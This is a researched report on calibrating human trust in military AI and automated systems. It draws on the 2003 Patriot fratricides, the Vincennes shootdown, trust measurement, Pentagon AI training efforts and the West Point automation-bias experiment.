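On the night of March 22, 2003, a British Tornado was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the plane's transponder, which should have answered coded queries from the ground to show that it was friendly, had a fault its crew did not know about. As the Tornado descended, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Patriot battery's crew saw a missile symbol coming straight at them, queried it, got no answer and fired, killing both airmen.

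The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on teaching them to recognize false alarms. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace that might have made them doubt the symbol. FlightGlobal, citing a separate report by US Central Command, described the operators as newly trained.

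The Tornado's loss was an error of commission, since people acted on a wrong output. It also shows that a human decision may add little. Kahn and colleagues (2024) point out that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement.

Commanders then tried to add a human check before firing. Hawley recounts that they kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. When radar interference produced a false missile track, the tactical director at battalion level gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, searched with its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

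Overtrust explains this second case less well, because the commanders had already become more cautious. At that moment, the tactical director lacked an accurate idea of what the machine would do next. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the engagement after launch, which would make this case an error of omission as well. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and the board's reasoning showed hindsight bias.

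Razin and Alexander judge the operators more harshly, writing that in both cases they had the ability and the time to see that the tracks were not missiles. They may be right about the time, but a minute is enough only for someone who has practiced spotting false alarms, and the British findings suggest that the operators who shot down the Tornado had not.

Patriot's success against missiles was also a poor guide to how often it would mistake an aircraft for one. According to Razin and Alexander, it intercepted all nine of the ballistic missiles it engaged in the 2003 war. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Defense Science Board count of nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. If the system had misread just one sortie in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine true ones,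 so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. A crew who knew only that Patriot was right about 99.99 percent of aircraft would not have expected so large a share of false alarms. Testing before the war was on a far smaller scale, with a few intercept tests against aircraft, tens of passes by live planes and hundreds of simulated flights.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to engage anything without specific permission, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to request permission, so Hawley writes that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. US forces had gone from something close to "always rely" to "never rely," in the terms of the worked example. With so many friendly planes in the air, "never rely" may have been the better of the two blanket policies,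 but it would have left troops on the ground exposed to any further missiles. Hawley supports automatic operation for defense against large salvos, where operators who undertrusted the system and held it back would be overwhelmed.

### What Aegis showed the crew of the *Vincennes*

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military planes shared. The *Vincennes* tracked it with Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and missiles, and shot it down about seven minutes later. About 290 people died.

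Writers on automation often treat this as the reverse of the Patriot cases. Kahn and colleagues (2024) state that Aegis identified the plane as a civilian aircraft climbing from takeoff, and Kahn and colleagues (2026) add that the crew rejected this output. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) supports the part about climbing but not the part about identification. Its reconstruction from the ship's data tapes and from testimony shows that the crew had several displays, which did not all contain the same information:

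- The text read-outs on operators' consoles gave the plane's altitude, which rose steadily until the missiles hit. They also gave its transponder signal, Mode III with the code 6760, which was the code the control tower had assigned to the airliner.
- The large screens in front of the captain gave position, course and speed but could not show altitude as it changed. During the engagement, a crew member tagged the track "F-14", the name of a fighter that Iran flew.
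- A separate indicator for querying transponders briefly showed a Mode II signal with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner was not sending Mode II. The operator had left the query aimed at the airfield, and the signal may have come from a military plane on the ground there.

None of these identified the plane as an airliner. Aegis supplied data that fitted one, but people had to draw the conclusion. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Mode III did not show that the plane was civilian, because Iranian military planes used it too. The ships were under a standing order to treat every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy."

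The crew had some reason for their mistake. The officer coordinating air defense accepted the Mode II signal as genuine but had a sailor check the flight schedule, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. The sailor didn't find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the plane was late, and its departure airport and destination were in different time zones.

The crew contradicted the system about the plane's altitude. In about the last minute before the captain fired, a petty officer began calling out that the plane was descending toward the ship and gaining speed. His own console would have shown it passing 11,000 feet and climbing. The captain's chief adviser on air defense passed the report on without looking at the console in front of him. He later said he knew the men who had reported it and had "no reason to doubt them." Doctors who studied the crew's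 testimony suggested that, under stress, the crew had rejected information that did not fit the attack they expected.

The adviser trusted his shipmates too much and did not consult the machine at all. This was hardly algorithm aversion, since there is no sign that he weighed the machine's figure and preferred his own. More trust in the displays would not always have helped either, because the large screen showed the label "F-14" beside the radar data, although the label was only a shipmate's guess. Operators can mistake a guess for a sensor reading in any system that mixes the two without marking which is which.

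Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist of US Central Command thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the captain's decision, given the other signs of danger and the few minutes available. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared the investigation's findings with Crowe's early public statements, in which he had said the plane was diving.

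Kahn and colleagues (2024) compare Patriot and Aegis to argue that an organization can create automation bias or restrain it. The two systems have similar functions, and each can fire without human action. But the Army made automatic engagement the default, while the Navy had several trained sailors identify contacts and taught them that equipment fails. The comparison is useful, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The manual quoted as evidence of the Navy's attitude dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, and a handful of accidents is too few to establish what doctrine caused. It is safer to conclude that skepticism about machines does not by itself produce good judgment, since the same manual told sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if they were short of time and had no correct transponder reply.

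*Machine Failing* looks for the causes earlier, in how the armed forces buy and develop software. One of Crowe's recommendations, that the large screen show whether a contact was ascending or descending, fits that view. The captain was already looking at that screen, so the change would have shown him the key fact without requiring anyone to trust Aegis more.

### What questionnaires measure

To find miscalibration before an accident, a force has to measure trust, and most researchers do this by asking people. Razin and Alexander count more than 60 questionnaires, of widely varying quality, for trust in automation, robots and computers. Some give a single score for how much a person trusts a system, while others break trust into parts to show in what ways the person trusts it and why.

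The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which Wojton and colleagues published in 2020, is a short example of the second type. People rate nine statements on a seven-point scale. Some are about their understanding of the system, such as whether they know its limits, and the rest are about its performance, such as whether it works consistently. The test takes a few minutes, so testers can use it between missions without tiring operators.

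Any such questionnaire records what people believe, including mistaken beliefs about how well they understand the system. An hour earlier, the tactical director in the F/A-18 case might well have reported knowing how Patriot worked. A single overall score also hides how trust varies with conditions. An operator who trusts the classifier completely in clear weather and not at all under jamming may give the same middling score as one who half trusts it everywhere, though the first is far better calibrated.

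Rank also makes trust harder to measure. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024), in *Trust equals less death*, interviewed ten people in British defense and security. Less senior interviewees tended to describe trust as complete and unquestioning, while pilots and others with more control over their work wanted to be able to check the system and take over. One interviewee said, "I trust something because I'm told to." Ten interviews are too few to show how common that attitude is, but a high trust score from someone who holds it measures obedience and would stay high if the software got worse.

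### What operators' choices and bodies reveal

Software can log every output that an operator accepts or overrides, so this measure does not depend on what operators are willing to say. But the acceptance rate alone does not show whether an operator relies on the classifier in the right conditions. In the worked example where conditions are clear 70 percent of the time, an operator who relies on the classifier only when it is clear will accept 70 percent of its outputs and be right 90.5 percent of the time. An operator who accepts the same share at random will be right only about 83 percent of the time.

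Counting right and wrong outputs separately is more informative. The share of wrong outputs that an operator accepts indicates overreliance, and the share of right outputs that the operator rejects indicates underreliance. But an operator who accepts an output may have reached the same conclusion independently. Experimenters address this by recording a person's answer before and after the advice, as Kahn and colleagues (2026) did with West Point cadets. In real operations, the right answer is often unknown at the time. The logs also leave out most errors of omission, because when the system misses a truck and the operator never looks for it, there is no output to accept or reject.

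According to Razin and Alexander, too much explanation can raise acceptance without trust, as exhaustion and orders can. It can overload operators until they follow the system simply because they cannot handle more work.

Physiological measures could indicate trust without relying on what operators say or choose to do. In its Air Combat Evolution program, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) fitted a jet trainer with sensors to gauge how pilots responded while software handled the flying. Such measures could help because a pilot who claims to trust the software may still keep glancing at the controls. But the body reacts to many things at once. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) point out in *CRiDiT* that heart rate reflects stress but not necessarily trust. A dogfight is stressful whoever is flying, so a pilot's raised heart rate does not necessarily indicate distrust of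 the software.

Razin and Alexander recommend combining methods to see whether people who say they trust a system also act as if they do. If the measures agree, they are more likely to be measuring trust, but agreement does not show whether the trust is deserved.

### Why a rising trust score says nothing about calibration

Calibration compares a person's trust with the machine's trustworthiness, so measuring it takes evidence about both. Ding and colleagues built a prototype chatbot that makes this comparison while people use it. The program estimates the user's trust on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly from whether the user accepts its answers and partly from the user's own ratings. It then subtracts an estimate of the system's trustworthiness on the same scale. A large positive difference counts as overtrust and a large negative one as undertrust.

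Fifteen sessions on hiring, finance and law exposed a weakness in the method, which started its estimate of trustworthiness from a general benchmark and not from evidence about the task at hand. The classifier in the worked example has an average accuracy of 84.5 percent in the first setting, so an operator whose trust came out at 0.85 would look almost perfectly calibrated. Under jamming, the same operator would be trusting a system that is right 60 percent of the time. Ding and colleagues conclude that a calibration test should compare the underlying evidence and not just two summary numbers. Their sessions involved civilian office tasks, but the problem would be worse in war, where conditions change faster and an enemy is trying to change them.

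Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation with the Pentagon's research and engineering office in 2023 to develop methods for assessing how trustworthy AI systems are and how far their operators trust them. Measuring both matters because trust scores are easy to collect, and readers can easily assume that a higher score is better.

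Suppose a course moves every operator from never relying on the classifier to always relying on it, and trust scores double. Accuracy rises from 80 to 84.5 percent in a unit that mostly works in clear conditions, but falls from 80 to 70.5 percent in a unit that often faces jamming. Trust scores are the same in both units, so they can't be used to tell which one the course harmed.

A falling trust score can be a good sign. If a course teaches operators who had accepted every classifier output to ignore the classifier under jamming, they will rely on it less and probably report less trust in it overall. In the mostly clear setting, their accuracy rises from 84.5 to 90.5 percent. An office that judged the course by its effect on trust would cancel it despite this improvement.

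A better test, based on Jacovi and Miller's idea of warranted trust, would check whether trust changes when only the system changes. Testers could jam the classifier in an exercise without announcing it, see whether operators accept fewer of its outputs, and then stop the jamming to see whether acceptance recovers. They would have to stage the failures because an operator may serve through a whole campaign without encountering a rare one. Hawley's account of Patriot suggests that such exercises would reveal problems. In tests of Patriot's software upgrades since 2003, mistakes like those behind the shootdowns have continued, particularly when events depart from the script.

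## Education and training: what operators are taught and whether it works

Staged failures can show that operators trust a system more or less than its reliability warrants. Armed forces use education and training to teach operators to judge this better. Education covers how AI works and fails in general, while training covers what a particular system does, where its limits lie and which drills to follow when it goes wrong.

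An image analyst's education might cover how a classifier learns from labeled examples and does worse on anything unlike them. Training on a particular classifier might cover its tendency to confuse farm trailers with rocket launchers. An analyst with only the education knows that the software will fail somewhere but not where, and one with only the training may not recognize a failure that the training didn't cover. The Patriot crews of 2003 were trained to react quickly and trust the system, which did not help them spot a false alarm.

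Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) argue in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that users need a working idea of what a system can do, when it is likely to succeed and where it fails in order to calibrate their trust. They write about schools and want teachers to make calibrated trust an explicit goal. In their sample lesson, pupils sort animal cards by visible features, draw the sorting rules as a tree and then program them, starting with a ready-made version, then changing it and finally building their own. A pupil who adds a bat to the cards and sees the tree classify it as a bird learns about the system's limits better than they would from a slide.

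The proposal is based on earlier research rather than a trial of the lessons. Haritz and colleagues report two findings relevant to any course. In a review of 126 school activities, almost 60 percent of the entries on the most common kind of machine learning stayed at the shallowest levels, where pupils press buttons or run a finished model. Also, knowing more about AI tends to lower people's trust in a system they can't see into, while finding it useful tends to make them rely on it more. A course that teaches both hallucinations and time-saving tricks may therefore lower students' trust in AI while increasing their reliance on it.

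In *Trust in AI*, a study from the British defense institute RUSI and the defense company QinetiQ, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue that commanders as well as operators need training and experience in *how* to trust a model's inputs, process and outputs. A commander looking at a list of targets might ask how old the imagery is, how the software ranks the targets and how often its top choice has been wrong. Balis and O'Neill want commanders to be able to challenge an AI system as well as work with it. They think the organization around the AI is harder to get right than the training. A course can do little for an operator whose headquarters punishes delay.

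### The 2020 Education Strategy

The Pentagon planned its AI education before it had a policy on warfighter trust. Congress required a strategy, and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the department's chief information officer delivered one in 2020. In it, the Department of Defense (2020) called for teaching new skills across the entire workforce in support of the "widescale adoption of AI." The strategy sorts people into six roles:

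| Role | Who belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Lead AI | Senior leaders who set policy and doctrine |
| Drive AI | Managers who see that the department gets suitable AI tools |
| Create AI | Engineers and data scientists who build the tools |
| Embed AI | Specialists who install and maintain the tools in the field |
| Facilitate AI | People who represent users' needs to the engineers |
| Employ AI | End users, including most operators |

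Sorting people by role makes sense because a classifier's buyers need to know what to ask about its test data, and its users need to know when to doubt it. But the roles describe what people do with AI in general, not which system they use. The strategy is therefore mostly about education, and system-specific training falls to whoever fields the system, which under the 2022 Pathway is often the vendor.

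### Courses and mandates for generative AI

The largest current training effort is for GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI assistants. In his letter introducing it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all staff to start using it immediately in their daily work. He added that AI should be their "teammate," according to the Air Force's Personnel Center, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Staff can take free live or on-demand courses on each assistant.

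The order to use the tools reached far more people than the courses did. By late June 2026, more than 1.6 million people had used the platform, according to CDAO. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reports that Emil Michael said that month that 50,000 had signed up for training and there was still a waiting list. Even if all of them got places, only about one user in thirty would have taken a course. Others may have learned through on-demand lessons or local events, such as the one described in the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*, but there is no public count of them.

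Michael was not worried. He said the platform had guardrails and clear written policies, and compared it to a web browser, which people could also use for things the department forbids. The comparison addresses misuse but not misplaced trust. No policy forbids a staff officer from pasting a false figure into a report to Congress because the assistant stated it fluently. Michael also said he was talking about the average employee, not warfighters in Central Command, so the risk was mostly to paperwork. But he expected the uses to grow more demanding as users became familiar with the tools, and by then they will have formed habits on easier work.

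The Department of Defense says it designed the training sessions to "build confidence in using AI" and to help staff realize its full potential. Nervous beginners may well need confidence, but persuasion alone could produce it, so a course with that aim needs some check that students' confidence matches what the assistant can do.

No public account of these courses describes such a check, though it would not be hard to devise. An instructor could give students ten machine-drafted paragraphs before the course and ten after it, plant errors in half of them, and let students consult the sources. A good course would reduce both the number of flawed paragraphs they accept and the number of sound ones they reject. Enrollment figures and satisfaction surveys don't measure either.

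Congress has added a narrower requirement that the Pentagon revise its cybersecurity training by December 18, 2026, to cover AI-related challenges, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025), an entry in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. This could teach staff to recognize attacks that use AI or target AI systems. The requirement does not cover the separate skill of knowing when to believe a system that has not been compromised.

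### Practice with planted errors

Psychologists have tried teaching operators to check a machine by making it fail during training. The operator first learns to do the task by hand, because catching a machine's mistakes requires knowing what a right answer looks like. The operator then works with an automated aid that is usually right. The instructor makes it give wrong advice without warning, and the operator either catches the mistake or learns afterward what the consequences would have been. In a later test, the aid fails again, and the software records which readings the operator looked at before accepting its advice.

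Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it might fail. The first group later checked significantly more of the information needed to verify the aid's advice. People who followed false advice in the test tended to be those who checked least.

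This was a small study of a civilian task, but it measured behavior, which makes its result more useful than a change in a trust score. The result is also plausible, because an operator who has shut the wrong valve on a machine's advice is more likely to remember that the machine can be wrong than one who has only read a warning that it may make mistakes.

A later experiment showed that the effect of training with planted errors depends on the kind of error. In *Experience of automation failures in training* (2016), Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process with an automatic repair system. The system always worked for one group, detected faults but misdiagnosed them for another, and missed faults for the third. A week later, everyone faced both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias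 when the system misdiagnosed a fault. They had apparently learned to watch for faults the system missed, but to trust its diagnosis when it reported one.

An imagery course could make the same mistake. If instructors plant only trucks that the system failed to mark, analysts will learn to search photographs without boxes but may still accept a box around a farm trailer. The course needs both kinds of error, ideally under the conditions where the real system is weak. Random errors would teach analysts to be suspicious everywhere, which lowers trust without calibrating it.

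Sauer and colleagues also found that the differences in trust between their groups disappeared during the test. A questionnaire at the end of the course would have recorded a difference that didn't last through the next session.

It is harder to decide how often to plant errors. Suppose a system is wrong once in a thousand cases. A realistic exercise of 100 cases would probably contain no errors, so the instructor might plant ten. Graduates would then expect errors a hundred times more often than they meet them. Some might distrust a good system, and others might go back to accepting everything after a few weeks without errors. Repeating the exercise every few months would help more than a longer first course. Planting errors in daily work would help even more. That would be possible with an AI office assistant, but on a live air-defense console a planted false track could get someone killed.

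### Telling users a model's limits

It would be much cheaper to tell people where a system is weak before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this on 418 adults in the UK with an AI that judges whether a skin blemish is melanoma. Participants first learned what was on the screen: the photograph, a melanoma score, a score for how closely the case resembled the AI's training data, and a map of the areas that had most influenced its prediction. They then received one of five introductions:

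- One group saw no example predictions.
- One saw two confident predictions.
- One saw two unconfident predictions.
- One saw a confident and an unconfident prediction.
- One saw the same mixture and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's prediction sharply, even though the blemish was the same.

All participants then rated 15 predictions on how much they trusted each one, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was likely to be. The 10% who best estimated the AI's accuracy could earn a £1.50 bonus, so participants had a reason to think about accuracy but no reason to report high or low trust.

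The warning about limits had a partial effect. People who received it gave different case-by-case ratings from people who saw no examples, and their calibration differed on three of the six measures for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. The two groups also differed on a general questionnaire about trust in the AI, but not after the researchers controlled for participants' general readiness to trust and similar factors. Whether people had seen confident or unconfident examples made no difference. On average, the introductions accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in how well people's case-by-case trust was calibrated.

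The set of 15 predictions people happened to see accounted for far more of the variation in calibration, about 31 percent. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that experience of a system matters more than an introduction to it. But part of the result comes from how they measured calibration, which was mainly as the distance between a person's trust and the AI's performance on that person's set. Someone who trusted the AI equally on every set would look well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on another, even if they noticed no difference between them. The sets explained only about 6 percent of the variation in trust itself.

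Calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases. This is not surprising, since participants were never told which predictions were right and, not being doctors, could not judge for themselves. Many military users also lack this feedback. For example, an analyst may never learn whether the "rocket launcher" that a drone struck was really one.

Warnings could still help despite these results. The one in this experiment was vague about when the AI would fail in practice. Participants learned that blurring can change the result, which is education, but they received no training, such as a drill in taking another image when the first is blurred. A short warning with an instruction on what to do might work better, but this would also need testing.

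### Operators as handlers

Roff and Danks suggested that an autonomous weapon might need a specialist handler, as a military dog does. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, develops this idea into a proposal covering a system's whole life. Wood argues that an opaque system that adapts to its surroundings can behave in ways its operator neither wants nor expects, so it is misleading to call that person a "user", as if the system were a hammer. Armies already manage a similar problem with combat assault dogs. Handlers can't see into the dog's mind, but they learn when it is likely to misbehave and keep it muzzled at those times.

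For AI, the scheme would work in four stages:

1. During design, engineers choose features that will help handlers understand the system, such as records of its processes that they can inspect for errors.
2. During the system's training, the future handlers are present. They learn what data it trains on, watch the mistakes it makes and see how engineers correct them. They also try to trick or break it, so that they know its limits firsthand.
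3. In the field, an officer can order a handler to carry out a task with the system, but the handler decides whether using it there would be lawful and safe. The handler is also responsible for what it does.
4. Afterward, handlers join the technicians who diagnose and repair faults, and they have some say in whether and how to retrain the system.

The second stage is the most original part. Most military training begins after the product is finished, so operators see the remaining errors without learning what caused them. A handler who watched a classifier being trained on thousands of desert photographs and very few snowy ones would know without a manual that it might be unreliable in snow. Trying to break the system also resembles practice with planted errors, but it is more demanding because the handler has to work out where the errors are.

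Wood claims that familiarity matters more than transparency and gives the example of pet owners, who often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would. The example is less helpful than it looks because, as Wood concedes in a note, trust that comes from familiarity may not make an owner good at predicting what the animal will do, and some technical knowledge is needed too. Owners may therefore trust their animals more than their ability to predict them justifies. Familiarity with AI could have the same effect on handlers unless they make predictions and learn whether they were right. Before each trial, they could write down whether they expect the system to fail, and the unit could track how often they are right.

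In *Toward a Theory of Human-AI Co-Learning and Trustworthiness*, Diedrich, Riccio and colleagues (2023) suggest what handlers might watch for. They start from a method the US Army has tried in basic training, where recruits rate one another's behavior against written examples. The examples for "integrity" range from lying and cheating to being honest whatever the consequences. Diedrich and colleagues argue that soldiers could learn to read an AI's conduct in everyday tasks in a similar way. For example, a team might notice whether the sites an AI suggests for a radio actually hide its signal. They too cite working dogs as a precedent.

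This would give soldiers evidence from their own experience, which is better than a briefing. But everyday tasks mostly show how reliable an AI is in ordinary conditions. An AI could choose good radio sites for a year and still fail the first time an enemy feeds it false data. A recruit's honesty in small things is at least some evidence of character, but it is far less clear that an AI's performance on routine tasks carries over to harder ones in the same way. The theory is presented as testable, and this part of it still needs testing.

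Unlike a dog's mistake, Wood writes, a fault in networked software can spread to every weapon that runs it. Dogs err out of fear or excitement, while software errs because of bad data, programming mistakes or jamming, so handlers must look for different signs. Another danger is that soldiers become attached to robots that are meant to be expendable. Wood cites reports of a bomb-disposal soldier who brought a broken robot nicknamed "Scooby-Doo" to the repair shop in tears, and of another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover one.

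Wood proposes pairing the handler with the program and loading it into a drone or vehicle only before a mission. A handler who lost the drone could then still have the program as a partner, which might save some people from dying in attempts to rescue robots. But Wood also wants handlers to *view* the system as a collaborator, whether or not it is one, so that they stay alert to its independence. This is a problem because people also give their collaborators the benefit of the doubt, as the *Vincennes* crew did. Teaching handlers that the machine can surprise them would encourage the same caution without encouraging undue trust.

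Making handlers responsible gives them a strong reason to refuse a dangerous mission, but only if they can refuse. A sergeant who says no to a colonel because a drone "feels off" will need the organization's support. Otherwise the scheme is unfair, because it assigns blame without giving anyone more control.

### Cost, scale and software that changes

All three designs take more time and work than the simplest option, which is to send operators a link to a video. Even a one-day course for 1.6 million GenAI.mil users would take 1.6 million working days, or about 6,400 years of work at 250 days a year. Training with planted errors also requires people to build realistic exercises and correct the answers. A handler scheme takes operators away from their units for as long as the system is training.

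Extensive training is easiest to justify when a system is dangerous and has few operators. An air-defense missile battery might reasonably send its crew to spend weeks with the system's engineers. For an AI office assistant, a short lesson with planted errors may be all a department can afford, and much better than no training.

Scale is a deeper problem for the handler scheme. A dog usually has one handler, but a single classifier may have thousands of operators, and they can't all watch the engineers train it. A few handlers could attend and report what they learned, but the other operators' trust would again be secondhand and depend on the quality of those reports. A service also can't easily send people to watch a commercial model in training, because vendors treat their data and methods as trade secrets.

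Updates cause problems for every kind of system-specific training. In the earlier example, operators were right 80 percent of the time on their own and did best by relying on the classifier only in clear conditions. Suppose a course teaches them to do that, and an update then raises the classifier's accuracy under jamming from 60 to 90 percent but lowers it to 60 percent over snow. Operators who still follow the course will lose 10 percentage points of accuracy by ignoring the classifier under jamming and 20 by accepting its outputs over snow. Those who learned the old rule best may also take the longest to abandon it.

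A force can limit the damage by refusing updates between courses, but it must then live with known faults, and the unpatched Patriot computer at Dhahran shows how dangerous those can be. Alternatively, it can treat each major update as a new system and repeat the exercises that the change affects. Wood's fourth stage, in which handlers take part in retraining the software, helps because they learn about the change as it happens. Education outlasts training because an operator who understands that an update can change where a system is weak will at least look for the new weaknesses.

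### The West Point experiment

The best evidence on whether military instruction affects reliance comes from an experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Kahn and colleagues (2026) compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. The cadets took part in May 2025, and the comparison group had done the same task in 2022.

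Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practiced on five pictures without time pressure and learned after each whether they were right. Then they judged ten more in seven or ten seconds each, with the features partly or completely hidden. After most answers they received advice and could change their answers. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the source had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it. The advice was randomly right or wrong. In a ninth condition, participants received no advice.

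Kahn and colleagues set out three hypotheses. The first was that cadets would show more automation bias than the public, perhaps because military life rewards speed. The second was that cadets would show less because of their education and training. The third was that they would show less algorithm aversion in either case. The researchers tested these using the AI's advice in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check it.

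| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Kept their answer when the AI's advice was right | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The result contradicts the first hypothesis and supports the second. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, a gap very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001). A statistical model that allowed for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it gave a similar result. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated probability of following it was 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). Cadets' odds of being misled were about 60 percent lower.

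On the third hypothesis, the two groups were almost identical. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets were no less averse to algorithms, and report that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. However, the figures probably don't measure aversion. About half the advice was right by design, so cadets should have received correct advice in roughly 258 of the 516 rounds. To reject it in 229 of them, they would have had to start with the wrong answer nearly nine times in ten, yet they had been right 77 percent of the time during practice. The count seems to include everyone who kept their first answer when the advice was correct, and most of them presumably kept it because the AI agreed with them. The third hypothesis is therefore best treated as untested. The automation bias result doesn't have this flaw, because only changes from a right answer to a wrong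 one counted.

The experiment is also relevant to the Pentagon's idea of justified confidence. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way. Whether the source was a human or an AI made little difference to them. Members of the public changed their answers about equally often regardless of what they were told about testing.

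Kahn and colleagues interpret this as good calibration, but the "extensively tested" sources in this experiment were no more accurate than the others. The cadets were responding to the label rather than to the system's actual performance, and would have done the same if a vendor had written it. Paying attention to test evidence is a good habit, but it will help them only if whoever controls the label is honest.

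Scores for trust in AI were nearly the same in both groups, 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from 0 to 1. A ministry that used only a trust questionnaire would have found almost no difference between the groups, even though they differed by half in how often a machine misled them.

### Why the result can't be credited to training

West Point selects its cadets, so they may have been more careful, more competitive or better at judging shapes than the public before they arrived. Men made up 72 percent of the cadets but 43 percent of the public sample, and more of the cadets studied science or engineering. The cadets all attended an American institution, while the public sample came from countries as different as Sweden and China. Statistical adjustment can account for age and sex, but not for unmeasured qualities.

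Participation was also voluntary. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 (44.6 percent) completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The invitations went out through a compulsory course, so they reached students of every subject, but those who accepted may have been more diligent or more interested in AI than the rest.

The two surveys were conducted three years apart, and ChatGPT was released between them. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because recognizing an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology and most people still know little about AI. The first reason is sound for the task itself. The second is harder to accept, because a young person in 2025 had probably seen a chatbot make something up, and that could have made anyone wary without Army training.

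Skill at the task may also explain part of the gap. On the practice pictures, the public were right 52 percent of the time, about what guessing would produce. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so it would be unfair to call that a bias. The cadets could often see the right answer themselves, so taking advice could make them less accurate. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five pictures give only a crude measure of skill.

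It may also be that cadets simply change their minds less often. Across all kinds of advice, they switched a little more than half as often as the public. Because the advice was right only half the time, this reluctance to switch helped them. It would have hurt them badly with an AI that was right 95 percent of the time, but the experiment did not include one.

The cadets knew more about AI than the public did. About 14 percent of them answered both knowledge questions correctly, against 0.28 percent in the full public survey. But AI education may not be why they were harder to mislead, because a person's background in AI made no significant difference to automation bias in the statistical model. Something else may have protected them, such as practice in making decisions under pressure, which West Point also teaches. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify the mechanism.

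Finally, the experiment covers only errors of commission. An aircraft appeared every time, so nobody could miss one because the AI failed to report it. The participants were also cadets who worked at a desk for 12 minutes, in conditions very different from those a sergeant faces in the tenth hour of a shift.

### Does a little knowledge make things worse?

The public sample came from a larger study, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in the nine countries. It found that people with a little experience of AI were the most likely to rely on it too much. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to AI, and automation bias leveled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

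If the pattern also describes how one person changes while learning, a short course, such as an hour's introduction to GenAI.mil, could take a wary beginner to the most trusting part of the curve and leave them there. But the study compared different people at one moment and did not follow anyone through a course. Knowledge also made up only one-fifth of its measure of AI background, with familiarity and experience making up the rest, because just 25 of the 9,000 people got the knowledge questions right. So the curve may reflect exposure to AI more than education, since someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year may never have been taught anything about AI.

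Serving officers seem more discriminating, at least when they judge hypothetical systems. In *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025), Lushenko asked officers at US war colleges to judge imaginary military AI systems with varying features. This method, a conjoint experiment, shows which features affect people's judgments without asking them directly. The officers' trust depended on a system's technical characteristics, expected effectiveness and oversight. An earlier survey by Lushenko and Sparrow (2024) examined cadets' attitudes. Kahn and colleagues summarize this work as showing that military personnel trust AI in theory but hold a "conservative understanding" of how to use and oversee it.

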